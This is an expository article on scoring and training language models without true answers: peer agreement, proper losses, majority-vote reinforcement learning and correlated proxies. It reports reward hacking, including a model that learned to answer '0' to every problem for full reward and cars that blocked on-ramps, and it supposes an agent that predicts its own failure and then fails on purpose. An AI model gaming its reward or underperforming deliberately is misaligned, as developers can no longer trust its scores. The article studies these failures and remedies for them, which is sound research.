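Part of the difference between these results comes from averaging. Qiu and colleagues' domains contain more than 400 questions each on average, so the random variation in a domain's average score is about one-twentieth of that in a single answer's score. A signal too weak to pick out a correct answer can therefore still show which of two models is generally better. Wang and colleagues also averaged over many questions before selecting anyone. But Ding had to judge each question separately, and asking the same model 50 times does not remove a mistake it makes every time.

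Averaging also cannot correct a mistake that the peers share, so their independence matters. Repeated answers from one model are the least independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that increasing the randomness of a model's answers changed its most common answer on only 2.9% of questions. Models from different developers are better peers, but they are not fully independent. Ding paired GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models from Anthropic. When both models in a pair were wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. There were few shared errors, and for one of the three pairs the difference could have been luck.

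*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports much better results from models of different origins. Liu took 12 answers to each question from one model, Qwen3-235B, and tried several ways of choosing among them, including taking the most common answer and following the majority of a panel. The panel consisted of four models from different developers, each of which had solved the problem separately. On 30 AIME problems, the most common answer was right 11 times and the panel's choice 17 times, the most possible with the 12 answers available for each problem. On GPQA, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

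The gain does not prove that independence was responsible, because the panel members may have been better at mathematics than Qwen3-235B. Liu also compared panels of similar accuracy, and concludes that less correlated errors account for the improvement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that pooling answers works in mathematics because a checker can reject the wrong ones, not because agreement indicates truth. Liu's panel had no checker, which suggests that agreement alone can be informative in mathematics.

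Agreement between models works well as a score in mathematics because two models that make different mistakes will rarely reach the same number when a problem has a thousand possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. Ding's results fit this explanation, since the correlation between agreement and correctness was higher on AIME than on GPQA for every model and type of prompt.

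The number of options cannot be the whole explanation, though. Liu counted how often the entire panel agreed on the same wrong answer. This never happened on AIME, but it happened on 3% of GPQA questions, which have four options, and on 14% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with ten options per question. Some of these cases may be errors in the answer key, where the models all gave the right answer and were marked wrong. Ding found several GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

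How well these scores track accuracy also depends on how often the peers are right. The majority was right on at least 86% of questions in Wang and colleagues' forecasting contests, but the models in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study were usually wrong on Humanity's Last Exam. Scoring against a reference that is usually wrong rewards wrong answers, as the formula for agreement with an independent peer predicts.

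Most of the language models in these tests are old by the field's standards. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also used models from 2025. Ding and Liu included some Claude models from 2026, and Ding's small check on 48 GPQA questions suggests that the problem persists. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three Claude models, but when at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, those answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

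Newer models will get more of these questions right, which should make them better peers on average. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite earlier research that found models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. If that continues, newer models will make fewer mistakes, but agreement between them will be worse at revealing the mistakes that remain.

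## Why does training on the score change the question?

Most of these tests scored models that nobody had trained to score well. Training a model on a score changes its answers in whatever way raises that score, so a score that measured the old answers well may measure the new ones badly. Incentives that seemed irrelevant then matter, even if the model still has no goals, because they determine what it learns.

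### How training finds a strategist's answers

In reinforcement learning, a developer samples several answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the network to make answers with above-average scores more likely. This works even if the network has no information about the score, and the adjustment is the same whether a high score came from insight or from a loophole in the scoring rule.

Take the earlier questions on which "yes" is true 10% of the time and the evidence is right 80% of the time. Under output agreement with honest peers, a forecaster who saw "yes" earned 0.385 points on average for saying so and 0.615 for saying "no". Now replace her with a network that says "no" after seeing "yes" with probability *θ*. Its expected score on those questions is

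0.385(1 − *θ*) + 0.615*θ* = 0.385 + 0.23*θ*.

The score rises with *θ*, so training raises *θ* until the network outputs "no" for everything. The network reaches this point through many small adjustments, with no intention to mislead anyone, whereas a self-interested forecaster would reach it by reasoning about her peers. Like the earlier forecaster who ignored her signal, the network is then usually right but uninformative.

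*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model rewarded for matching its own most common answer could answer "0" to every maths problem. Its answers would always match, so it would always earn the full reward. This is the same uninformative equilibrium as everyone saying "yes". The players in the Halloween experiment had to find such an equilibrium without talking to one another, but samples from one network don't need to coordinate because they all come from the same weights.

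### A proper score as a loss

Developers often train a network by minimizing a number called the loss. Proper scoring rules make good losses for the same reason that they encourage honesty. A forecaster expects her best Brier score when she reports her belief. By the same arithmetic, a network gets its lowest average loss on a group of similar questions when its forecast matches how often the event happens in that group.

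Incentive compatibility therefore matters again, as a property of the loss. Even if the predictor is not strategic, the right forecast must still have the lowest loss. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) states the general result that the unique minimizer of a strictly proper loss is the true conditional distribution, meaning the real probability of each answer given the network's input.

Rewarding a network with one point for each right answer does not train it to match the true probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and the network answers "rain" with probability *q*. Its expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. Training therefore pushes the network toward always answering "rain", and *q* no longer reflects the 70% chance.

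*SanSi* (2026) describes a simple repair, subtracting the probability that the network gave to its answer. At *q* = 0.6, "rain" then scores 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 on average and "dry" scores 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so training raises *q*. At *q* = 0.7, both answers average zero, so the expected update is zero. On average, these updates follow the slope of the Brier score.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text, and it already uses a proper loss, the log score. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether this makes models calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They asked a model the same question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, models with only pretraining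 were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their explanation is that a model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by becoming less confident, and pretraining usually makes such easy improvements. Reinforcement learning on instructions broke the calibration, as did asking the model to reason at length before answering.

The guarantee about the minimum assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that the best predictor in a restricted family may be badly calibrated. For example, a model might only be able to forecast rain by multiplying an instrument reading by a constant. If readings of 1 and 2 are equally common and it rains half the time after each, the constant with the lowest Brier score is 0.3, so the model forecasts 30% and 60% when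 both should be 50%.

Training must also follow the slope of the loss accurately. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used the log score as a reward and compared several reinforcement learning methods on simulated questions whose true probabilities they knew. With one of them, GRPO, the model learned to predict 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available, for every category of question. The average gap between its forecasts and the observed frequencies was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for the other methods. A language model that predicted the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern.

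GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The division caused the overconfidence. A proper score discourages 99% forecasts by penalizing the rare misses heavily. But rewards within a group vary most when there is a miss, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks those penalties. Without the division, the forecasts were calibrated. Accuracy was the same either way, so a developer who checked only the share of correct answers would not have noticed the problem.

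A proper score can also fail as a reward when the network influences the outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that using a score to train an AI agent's confidence estimates is not the same as using it to train the agent's behaviour. An agent rewarded for predicting accurately whether it will succeed could predict failure and then fail on purpose, like a footballer who predicts a defeat and throws the game.

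### Training against fixed peers

Without ground truth, the score must use a peer's answer in place of the outcome. What the network learns then depends on where the peers' answers come from. The simplest source is a fixed file of answers.

A proper score against these answers is still proper, but for the wrong target. The loss is lowest when the network predicts the peer. If "yes" is true with probability *p*, and the peer is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true, the network learns to report

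0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

When the true probability is 0.95, the network forecasts 0.77, and its forecast would stay between 0.2 and 0.8 whatever it learned about the question.

This distortion is fairly harmless. It preserves the order of the forecasts, and anyone who knows that the peers are right 80% of the time can undo it by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6. The network can also become more accurate than its peers, because their independent mistakes largely average out over many training questions. On questions where it reports 0.77, the answer it favours is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for each peer.

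Shared mistakes do not average out. Suppose that on questions involving a popular misconception, the peers are right only 5% of the time. A true probability of 0.95 then becomes

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

If the network can recognise these questions, it will learn to state the misconception with about 90% confidence. The correction for 80% accurate peers would turn 0.095 into −0.175, which is not a valid probability. The independence of the peers' errors therefore matters for training as well as measurement. A peer's mistake lowers a good model's score during measurement, but training on that score can teach the model to repeat the mistake.

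Replacing individual answers with a majority vote removes independent mistakes, but it also hides how much the experts disagreed. If six of ten doctors call a lesion benign, the voted label is "benign", and a network trained on many such labels learns to be nearly certain. A network trained on the individual opinions learns 60%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes calibration against voted labels as consistent for the wrong quantity, which means that more data only bring the network closer to that quantity. The paper treats the spread of expert opinion as the right one. But when there is a hidden truth about the lesion, the 60% still predicts only what doctors will say, not whether the lesion is benign.

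If the peers give probabilities and the loss is the squared distance from their median, as in reciprocal scoring, the network learns to output the expected median for questions of that kind. This avoids the compression towards 50%, but the network also learns any bias in the median.

In all these variants, the loss has one best forecast for each kind of question, and the peers' answers do not change. The network may learn the wrong thing, but its errors cannot affect the target.

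### Training peers to match one another

Suppose instead that several models train at the same time, each on the squared distance between its forecast and the average of the others' forecasts. If they all forecast 70%, every loss is zero. The same is true if they all forecast 3% or 100%, so the loss does not favour the true forecast over any other shared forecast.

Where the models end up therefore depends on where they start and how they move. Let each of *N* models move a fraction *η* of the way towards the average of the others. If *q̄* is the average of all *N* forecasts, model *i* changes by

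*η*(average of others − *q*ᵢ) = *η* × *N*/(*N* − 1) × (*q̄* − *q*ᵢ).

These changes add up to zero because the models' differences from their average add up to zero. The average therefore stays fixed, and for moderate values of *η* every model gets closer to it.

For example, three models that start at 90%, 80% and 40% have an average of 70%. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, they go to 75%, 72.5% and 62.5%, and then to about 71%, 71% and 68%. They soon agree perfectly. Their average Brier score also improves by 0.09, whichever way the event turns out, because averaging cancels some individual error. But averaging the three original forecasts would have given the same improvement without training.

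Real updates will not be perfectly symmetric. If one model learns more slowly than the others, the group settles closer to that model's starting forecast. Suppose two models start at 90% and 50%, and the first learns three times as fast. They meet at 60%, whereas they would meet at 70% if they learned at the same rate. The model that moves least has the most influence on the final forecast, whether or not it is the most accurate. A shift shared by all the models does not change the loss, so the loss would not correct a bias that they all acquired during training.

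When models give yes-or-no answers and are scored by output agreement, training can lead them to give the same answer regardless of what they see, which is worse than leaving them at their average. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* describes graders who privately see a number for an essay's quality and are meant to report "high" if it exceeds a threshold. In its main example, the numbers follow a bell curve centered on zero and the threshold is 0.1. A grader who sees 0.11 should report "high", but thinks a peer is only 48% likely to do the same, so "low" has the higher expected score. Once graders near the threshold switch to "low", the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, and graders just above it have the same reason to switch. The threshold keeps rising until everyone reports "low" whatever they saw.

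A threshold of exactly zero would stay there, but any small change would start it drifting up or down. Although the graders in this example are self-interested, networks that adjusted their thresholds to raise their expected scores would drift the same way, because the expected score rises as the threshold moves away from zero in either direction.

A guarantee about equilibria does not establish what learners will converge to. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied pairs of "no-regret" learners, meaning that in the long run neither would have earned more per round by sticking to any single strategy. They proved that no peer score based on a fixed number of recent rounds leads every such pair to honest reporting. In their counterexample, the two learners follow a sequence of reports unrelated to what they see. Some narrower kinds of learner do converge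 under correlated agreement, though Feng and colleagues count it as success whether both learners end up reporting honestly or both end up reversing every answer.

### Training a model on its own majority

The peers can also be samples from the model being trained. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer serves as the label, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

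Developers usually limit how far each step can move the model. If π(*y*) is the current probability of answer *y* and π′(*y*) is the new one, the step maximises

Σ π′(*y*) [*r*(*y*) − *β* log(π′(*y*)/π(*y*))],

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so the expression in square brackets must be the same for every answer. It follows that

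π′(*y*) = π(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The majority answer's probability is multiplied by e^(1/*β*) before this rescaling, and every other answer's by 1. A full step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/*β*).

Suppose *β* is 1, a wrong answer has a probability of 40% and the right one has 35%, with the rest spread over many others. The odds of the wrong answer start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and grow by a factor of 2.72 at each step:

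| Full steps | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.6% |

The expected reward is the first of these probabilities, so a developer watching the reward would see it climb from 0.40 to 0.99. The calculation never uses the fact that the answer is wrong, so the right answer would also have reached 99% if it had started at 40%.

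The penalty in this calculation measures the distance from the latest version of the model, so each step multiplies the odds again. If it measured the distance from the original model, the odds would be multiplied only once, and the probability of the wrong answer would stay at 64%. But this depends on a strong penalty, since with *β* = 0.1 a single full step raises that probability to 99.99%.

In practice, each update goes only part of the way to the full step. He et al. prove that the model still converges to certainty if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability. The second assumption needs to be slightly stronger, since the probability could rise at every update and still level off at 50%. Their convergence rate also applies to full steps, and partial steps would be slower, though they would still move the model toward the majority answer.

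The majority is also less stable at the start than the table suggests. With 64 samples, the right answer in this example would be the majority about 30% of the time, and a few lucky rounds could make it the majority permanently.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes early luck more important. If a share *f* of the answers match the majority, the rewards have mean *f* and standard deviation √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so each matching answer gets a push of

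(1 − *f*)/√(*f*(1 − *f*)) = √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

The push on each matching answer is 1.22 when 40% of the answers match and 0.33 when 90% do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) identifies this as a danger, because the push is stronger when the majority is weak, and a weak majority is more likely to be wrong.

If training treated every question separately, the model would end up always giving its original majority answer. This can raise overall accuracy. Suppose that on six questions in ten, the original model gives the right answer 40% of the time, more often than any other answer. On the other four, it gives the right answer 35% of the time, but gives one wrong answer more often. A single answer from this model is right 38% of the time. After training, 60% of its answers are right, the same as majority voting would have achieved without training. But on the four questions in ten where the majority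 answer is wrong, accuracy falls from 35% to almost zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of such questions rises sharply with difficulty, so these losses will be concentrated on the hardest questions.

Training also ruins agreement as a measurement. Before training, a user could learn a little from seeing that 90% of the model's answers agreed on one question and only 40% on another. After training, nearly all the answers agree on every question, including those the model gets wrong.

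A real network uses the same weights to answer every question, so training on one problem can change its answers to others. This can help if what it learns is useful on those problems too. It also makes Zhang and colleagues' shortcut possible, because a tendency to answer "0" can spread from problems where "0" was popular to problems where it was not.

### Why an earlier correlation may not survive

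A well-tested score may still be unsafe to train on. Even if high-scoring answers have usually been right in the past, training a model to produce more of them may not produce more right ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains when this happens.

They start from a base policy, which here is the model before training. A proxy reward is "*r*-correlated" with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation of *r* over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. In this case, the proxy is the no-ground-truth score and the true reward is accuracy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

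One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars try to reduce everyone's travel time. Average speed is a sensible proxy, because faster traffic usually means shorter trips. But cars trained to maximise it learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while everyone else waited. Human drivers almost never do this, so data on human driving could not have revealed the problem. The paper tested five environments, including one that involved training a chatbot. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward before training, but training on the proxy alone left the true reward lower than it started.

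How much a correlation guarantees depends on how far training moves the model. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the original model, and call them *Z* for the truth and *Z̃* for the proxy. Let *w* be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The usual measure of distance here is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E[(*w* − 1)²],

where E is an average over the original model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. The true gain from training is *G* = E[(*w* − 1)*Z*], and the proxy gain is *P* = E[(*w* − 1)*Z̃*]. Therefore

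*P* − *rG* = E[(*w* − 1)(*Z̃* − *rZ*)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of *w* − 1 is χ². The average square of *Z̃* − *rZ* is 1 + *r*² − 2*r*², or 1 − *r*², because both rewards have a variance of 1 and their correlation is *r*. So *P* − *rG* is at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²), and rearranging gives

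*G* ≥ (*P* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*.

This is the bound in Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1, which also covers agents that take many actions in a row. The bound becomes more favourable to the developer as the proxy gain increases, and less favourable as the distance moved increases.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a sharper version:

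*G* ≥ *rP* − √(1 − *r*²) √(χ² − *P*²).

Raising the proxy by *P* requires a χ² of at least *P*², and only movement beyond that minimum can work against the truth. With a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of two standard deviations, the two bounds on the true gain are:

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.67 | +1.20 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.67 | −0.59 |

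Whether a given increase in the score guarantees an improvement therefore depends on how far the model moved to get it. Both guarantees end when χ² reaches *P*²/(1 − *r*²). A negative bound means that the correlation no longer rules out a fall in accuracy, not that accuracy will fall.

When the correlation *r* is weak, the guarantee holds only over a narrow range of χ². Training acts on individual answers, so *r* has to be the correlation for individual answers, not for a model's average over many questions. The highest such correlation Qiu and colleagues measured for the log-ratio score was 0.19. A proxy gain of 2 requires a χ² of at least 4, and with *r* at 0.19 the guarantee no longer holds once χ² reaches 4.15. A score good enough to rank models may therefore be far too weak to train them.

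Training a model toward rare answers uses up the allowance fastest. Making the model certain of an answer to which it originally gave probability *p* produces a χ² of 1/*p* − 1, which is 1.5 for an answer that started at 40% and 999 for one that started at 0.1%. A shortcut such as answering "0" to everything probably starts out rare on most questions, so past correlations tell us almost nothing about what happens once the model learns it. If the original model gave an answer zero probability, the bound does not apply, and the true reward for that answer could be anything.

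Laidlaw and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy during training. A penalty based on the logarithm of the probability ratio, as in the majority-vote calculation, is more common, but it barely restrains rare answers. For the answer that started at 0.1%, the logarithmic penalty is 6.9, while χ² is 999. With the √χ² penalty, the true reward ended above its starting level in all five environments. But these results use whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward, and the strength that the theory recommends depends on *r*. Someone with no ground truth can't calculate either strength, so they would have to use a value from questions that have resolved and hope that it also works for theirs.

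### Choosing a model instead of training one

A developer can also use a score to pick the best of several finished models. This optimizes for the score much less than training on it does, because nobody trained the candidates to score well. The relationship between score and accuracy should therefore be the same among the candidates as among other models of that kind.

Suppose ten models are drawn at random from a population in which scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy. The best score will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average. If accuracy rises linearly with score, the winner's expected accuracy is 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92 standard deviations above average. If accuracy has a standard deviation of five percentage points, that is about 4.6 points. The worst-case bounds are more pessimistic because they allow for the possibility that higher scores stop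 indicating higher accuracy among the top scorers. A developer can check for this on questions with known answers.

Selection can still go wrong if the peers share a misconception, as it did for the developer whose worse model scored 74 points and whose better one scored 69. But it can only choose among existing models. Suppose a score measures how often a model's repeated answers match, and one model in 1,000 gets a perfect score by answering "0" to everything. A developer who picks the top scorer from a group of ten has about a 1% chance of picking such a model. Training on the same score could turn any of the ten into a model that always answers "0".

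Repeating the selection removes this protection. If the developer holds many such contests, builds a new population of models that resemble the winners, and repeats this, the share of models that answer "0" to everything rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 63%, and is above 99.9% after the fourth round.

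## What happened when models were trained to agree?

Most attempts to train language models on agreement have used mathematics, because researchers can hide the true answers during training and check the model against them afterwards. Accuracy usually improves at first, sometimes as much as with training on the true answers, but it often collapses if training continues.

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for matching its own majority answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites one of its best results, in which the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's majority vote over 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2% on 500 problems from MATH. After training, even a single answer was more accurate on average than the majority vote had been before. The model could not have achieved this just by becoming surer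 of its original majority answers, so training on some problems must have helped with others. Shafayat and colleagues, also in 2025, used the same kind of reward and saw early gains, but found that long training could end in collapse.

### Gains that did not last

He et al. trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems, once using its own majority answers as labels and once using the true answers. They tested both versions on three sets of competition problems. At first the version trained on majority answers did as well as the other, and sometimes better. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

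Tuning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable settings combined, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

Four other rewards were based on the model's confidence in its own text. One was the probability of the whole response. Every extra word lowers that probability, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty per word, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest rewards to fail.

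He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using a confidence reward instead of a majority vote. Its default answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer.

Collapse also depended on the number of different problems. In 600-step runs, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. He and colleagues suspect that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour, and they found that its probabilities moved less with fewer problems. They therefore consider it fairly safe to train a model on a small test set that it is about to answer.

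But "safe" here means that the model's general ability survives. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. Training on them still improved accuracy on two separate competition tests. On the 32 problems, the model became steadily more consistent, and after 100 steps every majority answer was wrong. The original model would have been more useful for those problems, because its disagreements gave some warning of error.

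A developer could stop training before the collapse, but the right moment varies widely between models. Seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps under settings chosen to hasten the collapse. The models that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers, so He and colleagues propose the number of steps as an efficient way to choose a model, one that they say needs no labels. However, finding the collapse requires true answers, because they define it as the point where the reward almost never matches the one that true answers would give.

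### The model that answered 0

Zhang and colleagues had warned that a model rewarded for agreeing with itself could answer "0" to every problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues observed this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions with majority votes as the reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, its final answer to every question was 0.

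Rahman and colleagues print two of the model's responses. One question asks how to make a sugar solution of a certain strength, and the model's working reaches the right amount, 68.4 grams. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel, and the working contains the right formula. Both responses then give 0 as the final answer, and both earned the full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0. On these two problems, at least, the model could still do the science, but its final answer no longer depended on its reasoning.

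Majority voting helped only models that already had extra training in maths. A Llama model trained on maths problems got worse even as its reward rose.

The same models did much better with wrong labels that stayed fixed. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, determined once before training. On maths and science, the Qwen models still improved when 70% of the labels were wrong, while the Llama model did worse once half were wrong. This fits the idea that labels that change during training are more dangerous than fixed ones, though it isn't a clean test, because the remaining labels were true.

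### How wrong majority votes can still teach

Surprisingly, a model can learn from labels that are mostly its own mistakes. Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions. Each question contributes a direction in which to move the network's weights, and training moves them along the sum of these directions. In a typical batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore does little damage by itself, and the harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

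If the errors are unrelated, they add up like the steps of a random walk, in proportion to the square root of their number. The useful parts of the contributions share a direction, so they grow in proportion to the number of questions. Let *B* be the number of questions, *ε* the share with wrong labels, and *ρ* the average alignment between two questions' contributions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are parallel. If errors and true contributions are the same size, then the sideways error in the total, relative to the update that true answers would give, is

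√[*ε* × (1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*ₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*ₜ)],

where *ρ*ₑ is the alignment of the errors and *ρ*ₜ that of the true contributions. Wilson and colleagues measured a *ρ*ₜ of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right. With that value and 30% of labels wrong, the formula gives:

| | 256 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated (*ρ*ₑ = 0) | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Errors as aligned as the truth (*ρ*ₑ = 0.022) | 0.35 | 0.30 |

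A larger batch removes unrelated errors almost entirely but has little effect on shared ones.

In the maths problems studied, the errors from majority votes were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, as far as could be measured. Flipping 20% of the true labels at random also left the direction unchanged. Flipping 20% by a rule, which marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, cut the cosine between the corrupted-label and true-label updates from 1 to 0.29. At 30% the cosine was −0.13, so the network would have moved slightly away from the truth.

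Training confirmed that a model can improve on questions it never trained on. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model initially had a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in the test set. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. He and colleagues had similarly reported that training on a problem with a wrong answer could correct the model's answer to a different problem. Their evidence is weaker because they tested only two problems, and these were the same two whose answers the model had corrected when it trained on them alone.

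Training on true answers still improved accuracy more than training on majority votes. Over the same 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 24 and 26 points respectively.

The theory explains only individual updates, and 20 steps are too few to test whether the errors keep cancelling. There were already signs that they might not. The errors at different steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than a random walk. The share of responses with a readable final answer had also fallen, from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20. A tendency to answer 0 is an extreme case of a shared error, because it pushes the network the same way on every question. I expect it to matter little while it is rare and to dominate once it starts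 to win votes, which is consistent with both the early gains and the later collapse.

Fixing the labels in advance would stop them from drifting along with the model. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model, though nearly as accurate as fresh majority votes, gave much less of the update that true answers would have given.

Part of the early gain may have nothing to do with agreement. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even when their rewards are unrelated to correctness, and He and colleagues cite an explanation that early gains come from learning the right answer format. The Llama experiments are therefore a useful check, and their results were mostly worse.

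### Agreement with other models

A model's own samples repeat its mistakes, so other models should make better peers. Liu, whose panel of models had done well at choosing between answers to competition problems, also tried using such a panel for training. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered 6,000 grade-school maths problems eight times each. Liu kept up to two solutions per problem whose answer matched the consensus of three models from other developers, and fine-tuned the model on them. For comparison, Liu did the same with solutions that matched the model's own majority and with solutions that matched the true answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the 500 MATH problems:

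| Solutions kept if they match | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| The consensus of other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| The true answer | +5.5 | +10.5 |

The consensus recovered about 81% of the gain from true answers in both cases. It clearly beat the smaller model's own majority but not the larger model's. Liu suggests that the larger model's own answers were already reliable enough.

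These are single runs, so small differences mean little. On the grade-school problems, the larger model improved by 5.7 points with the consensus and only 1.7 with true answers, which is hard to explain except as noise or a quirk of the training. More importantly, Liu selected the solutions only once, before training, so the consensus could not change in response to the model, and the model could not be rewarded for finding a shortcut. The experiment is good evidence that other models' agreement can provide useful labels, but it doesn't test whether repeated training on agreement among models would collapse.

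### Attempts to prevent collapse

In the sugar problem, the model's reasoning was right and only its final answer was wrong. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to block this shortcut in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. Their method still rewards a response according to how many other samples reach the same answer, but the update applies only to the reasoning before the final answer. The model can't increase its reward simply by becoming more likely to write "0" in the answer box.

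They trained three models on 7,500 maths problems and tested them on nine benchmarks, which also covered coding, general knowledge and following instructions. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| | Before training | Majority vote | Final answer hidden | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
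| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The comparison is generous to majority voting, because where a run collapsed, Ye and colleagues reported its best point, which they found using labelled problems. Their own method also changes the reward in other ways. Hiding the answer accounts for between half a point and one point of the averages, but its main benefit is stability. Over ten passes through the data, the model trained by majority voting ended with almost no right answers, while the one trained by the new method stayed close to the performance of a model trained on true answers. When Ye and colleagues removed the mask that hides the answer, the collapse returned. Letting through a quarter of the usual update to the final answer was harmless, but half made the model gradually worse and three-quarters quickly ruined it.

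Hiding the final answer is the most convincing of the remedies, at least for models of this size. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary majority voting lasted longer than the small ones but also got worse eventually, so scale alone may not solve the problem. Even with the final answer hidden, however, reasoning that leads to a wrong majority answer still earns a higher reward than reasoning that leads to the correct one.

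Another approach is to pay for unusual answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large such a bonus must be. Suppose seven of eight samples give the same answer and one differs. Under majority voting, the seven earn 1 each and the odd one earns 0. Now add a bonus of −*c* log(share), where the share is the fraction of samples that gave the answer. The odd answer comes out ahead if

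*c* log 8 > 1 + *c* log(8/7),

which simplifies to *c* > 1/log 7, or about 0.51. Below that value, the majority answer keeps gaining until nothing else is left.

Their experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model agreed well with the calculation. They chose 128 problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, at least 95% of the samples gave the same answer on 66% to 79% of the problems where the samples had not been nearly unanimous at the start. With *c* at 0.6, this happened on at most 2% of those problems. The same bonus failed when they added it after GRPO's division by the standard deviation, where a bonus has to be two to three times as large.

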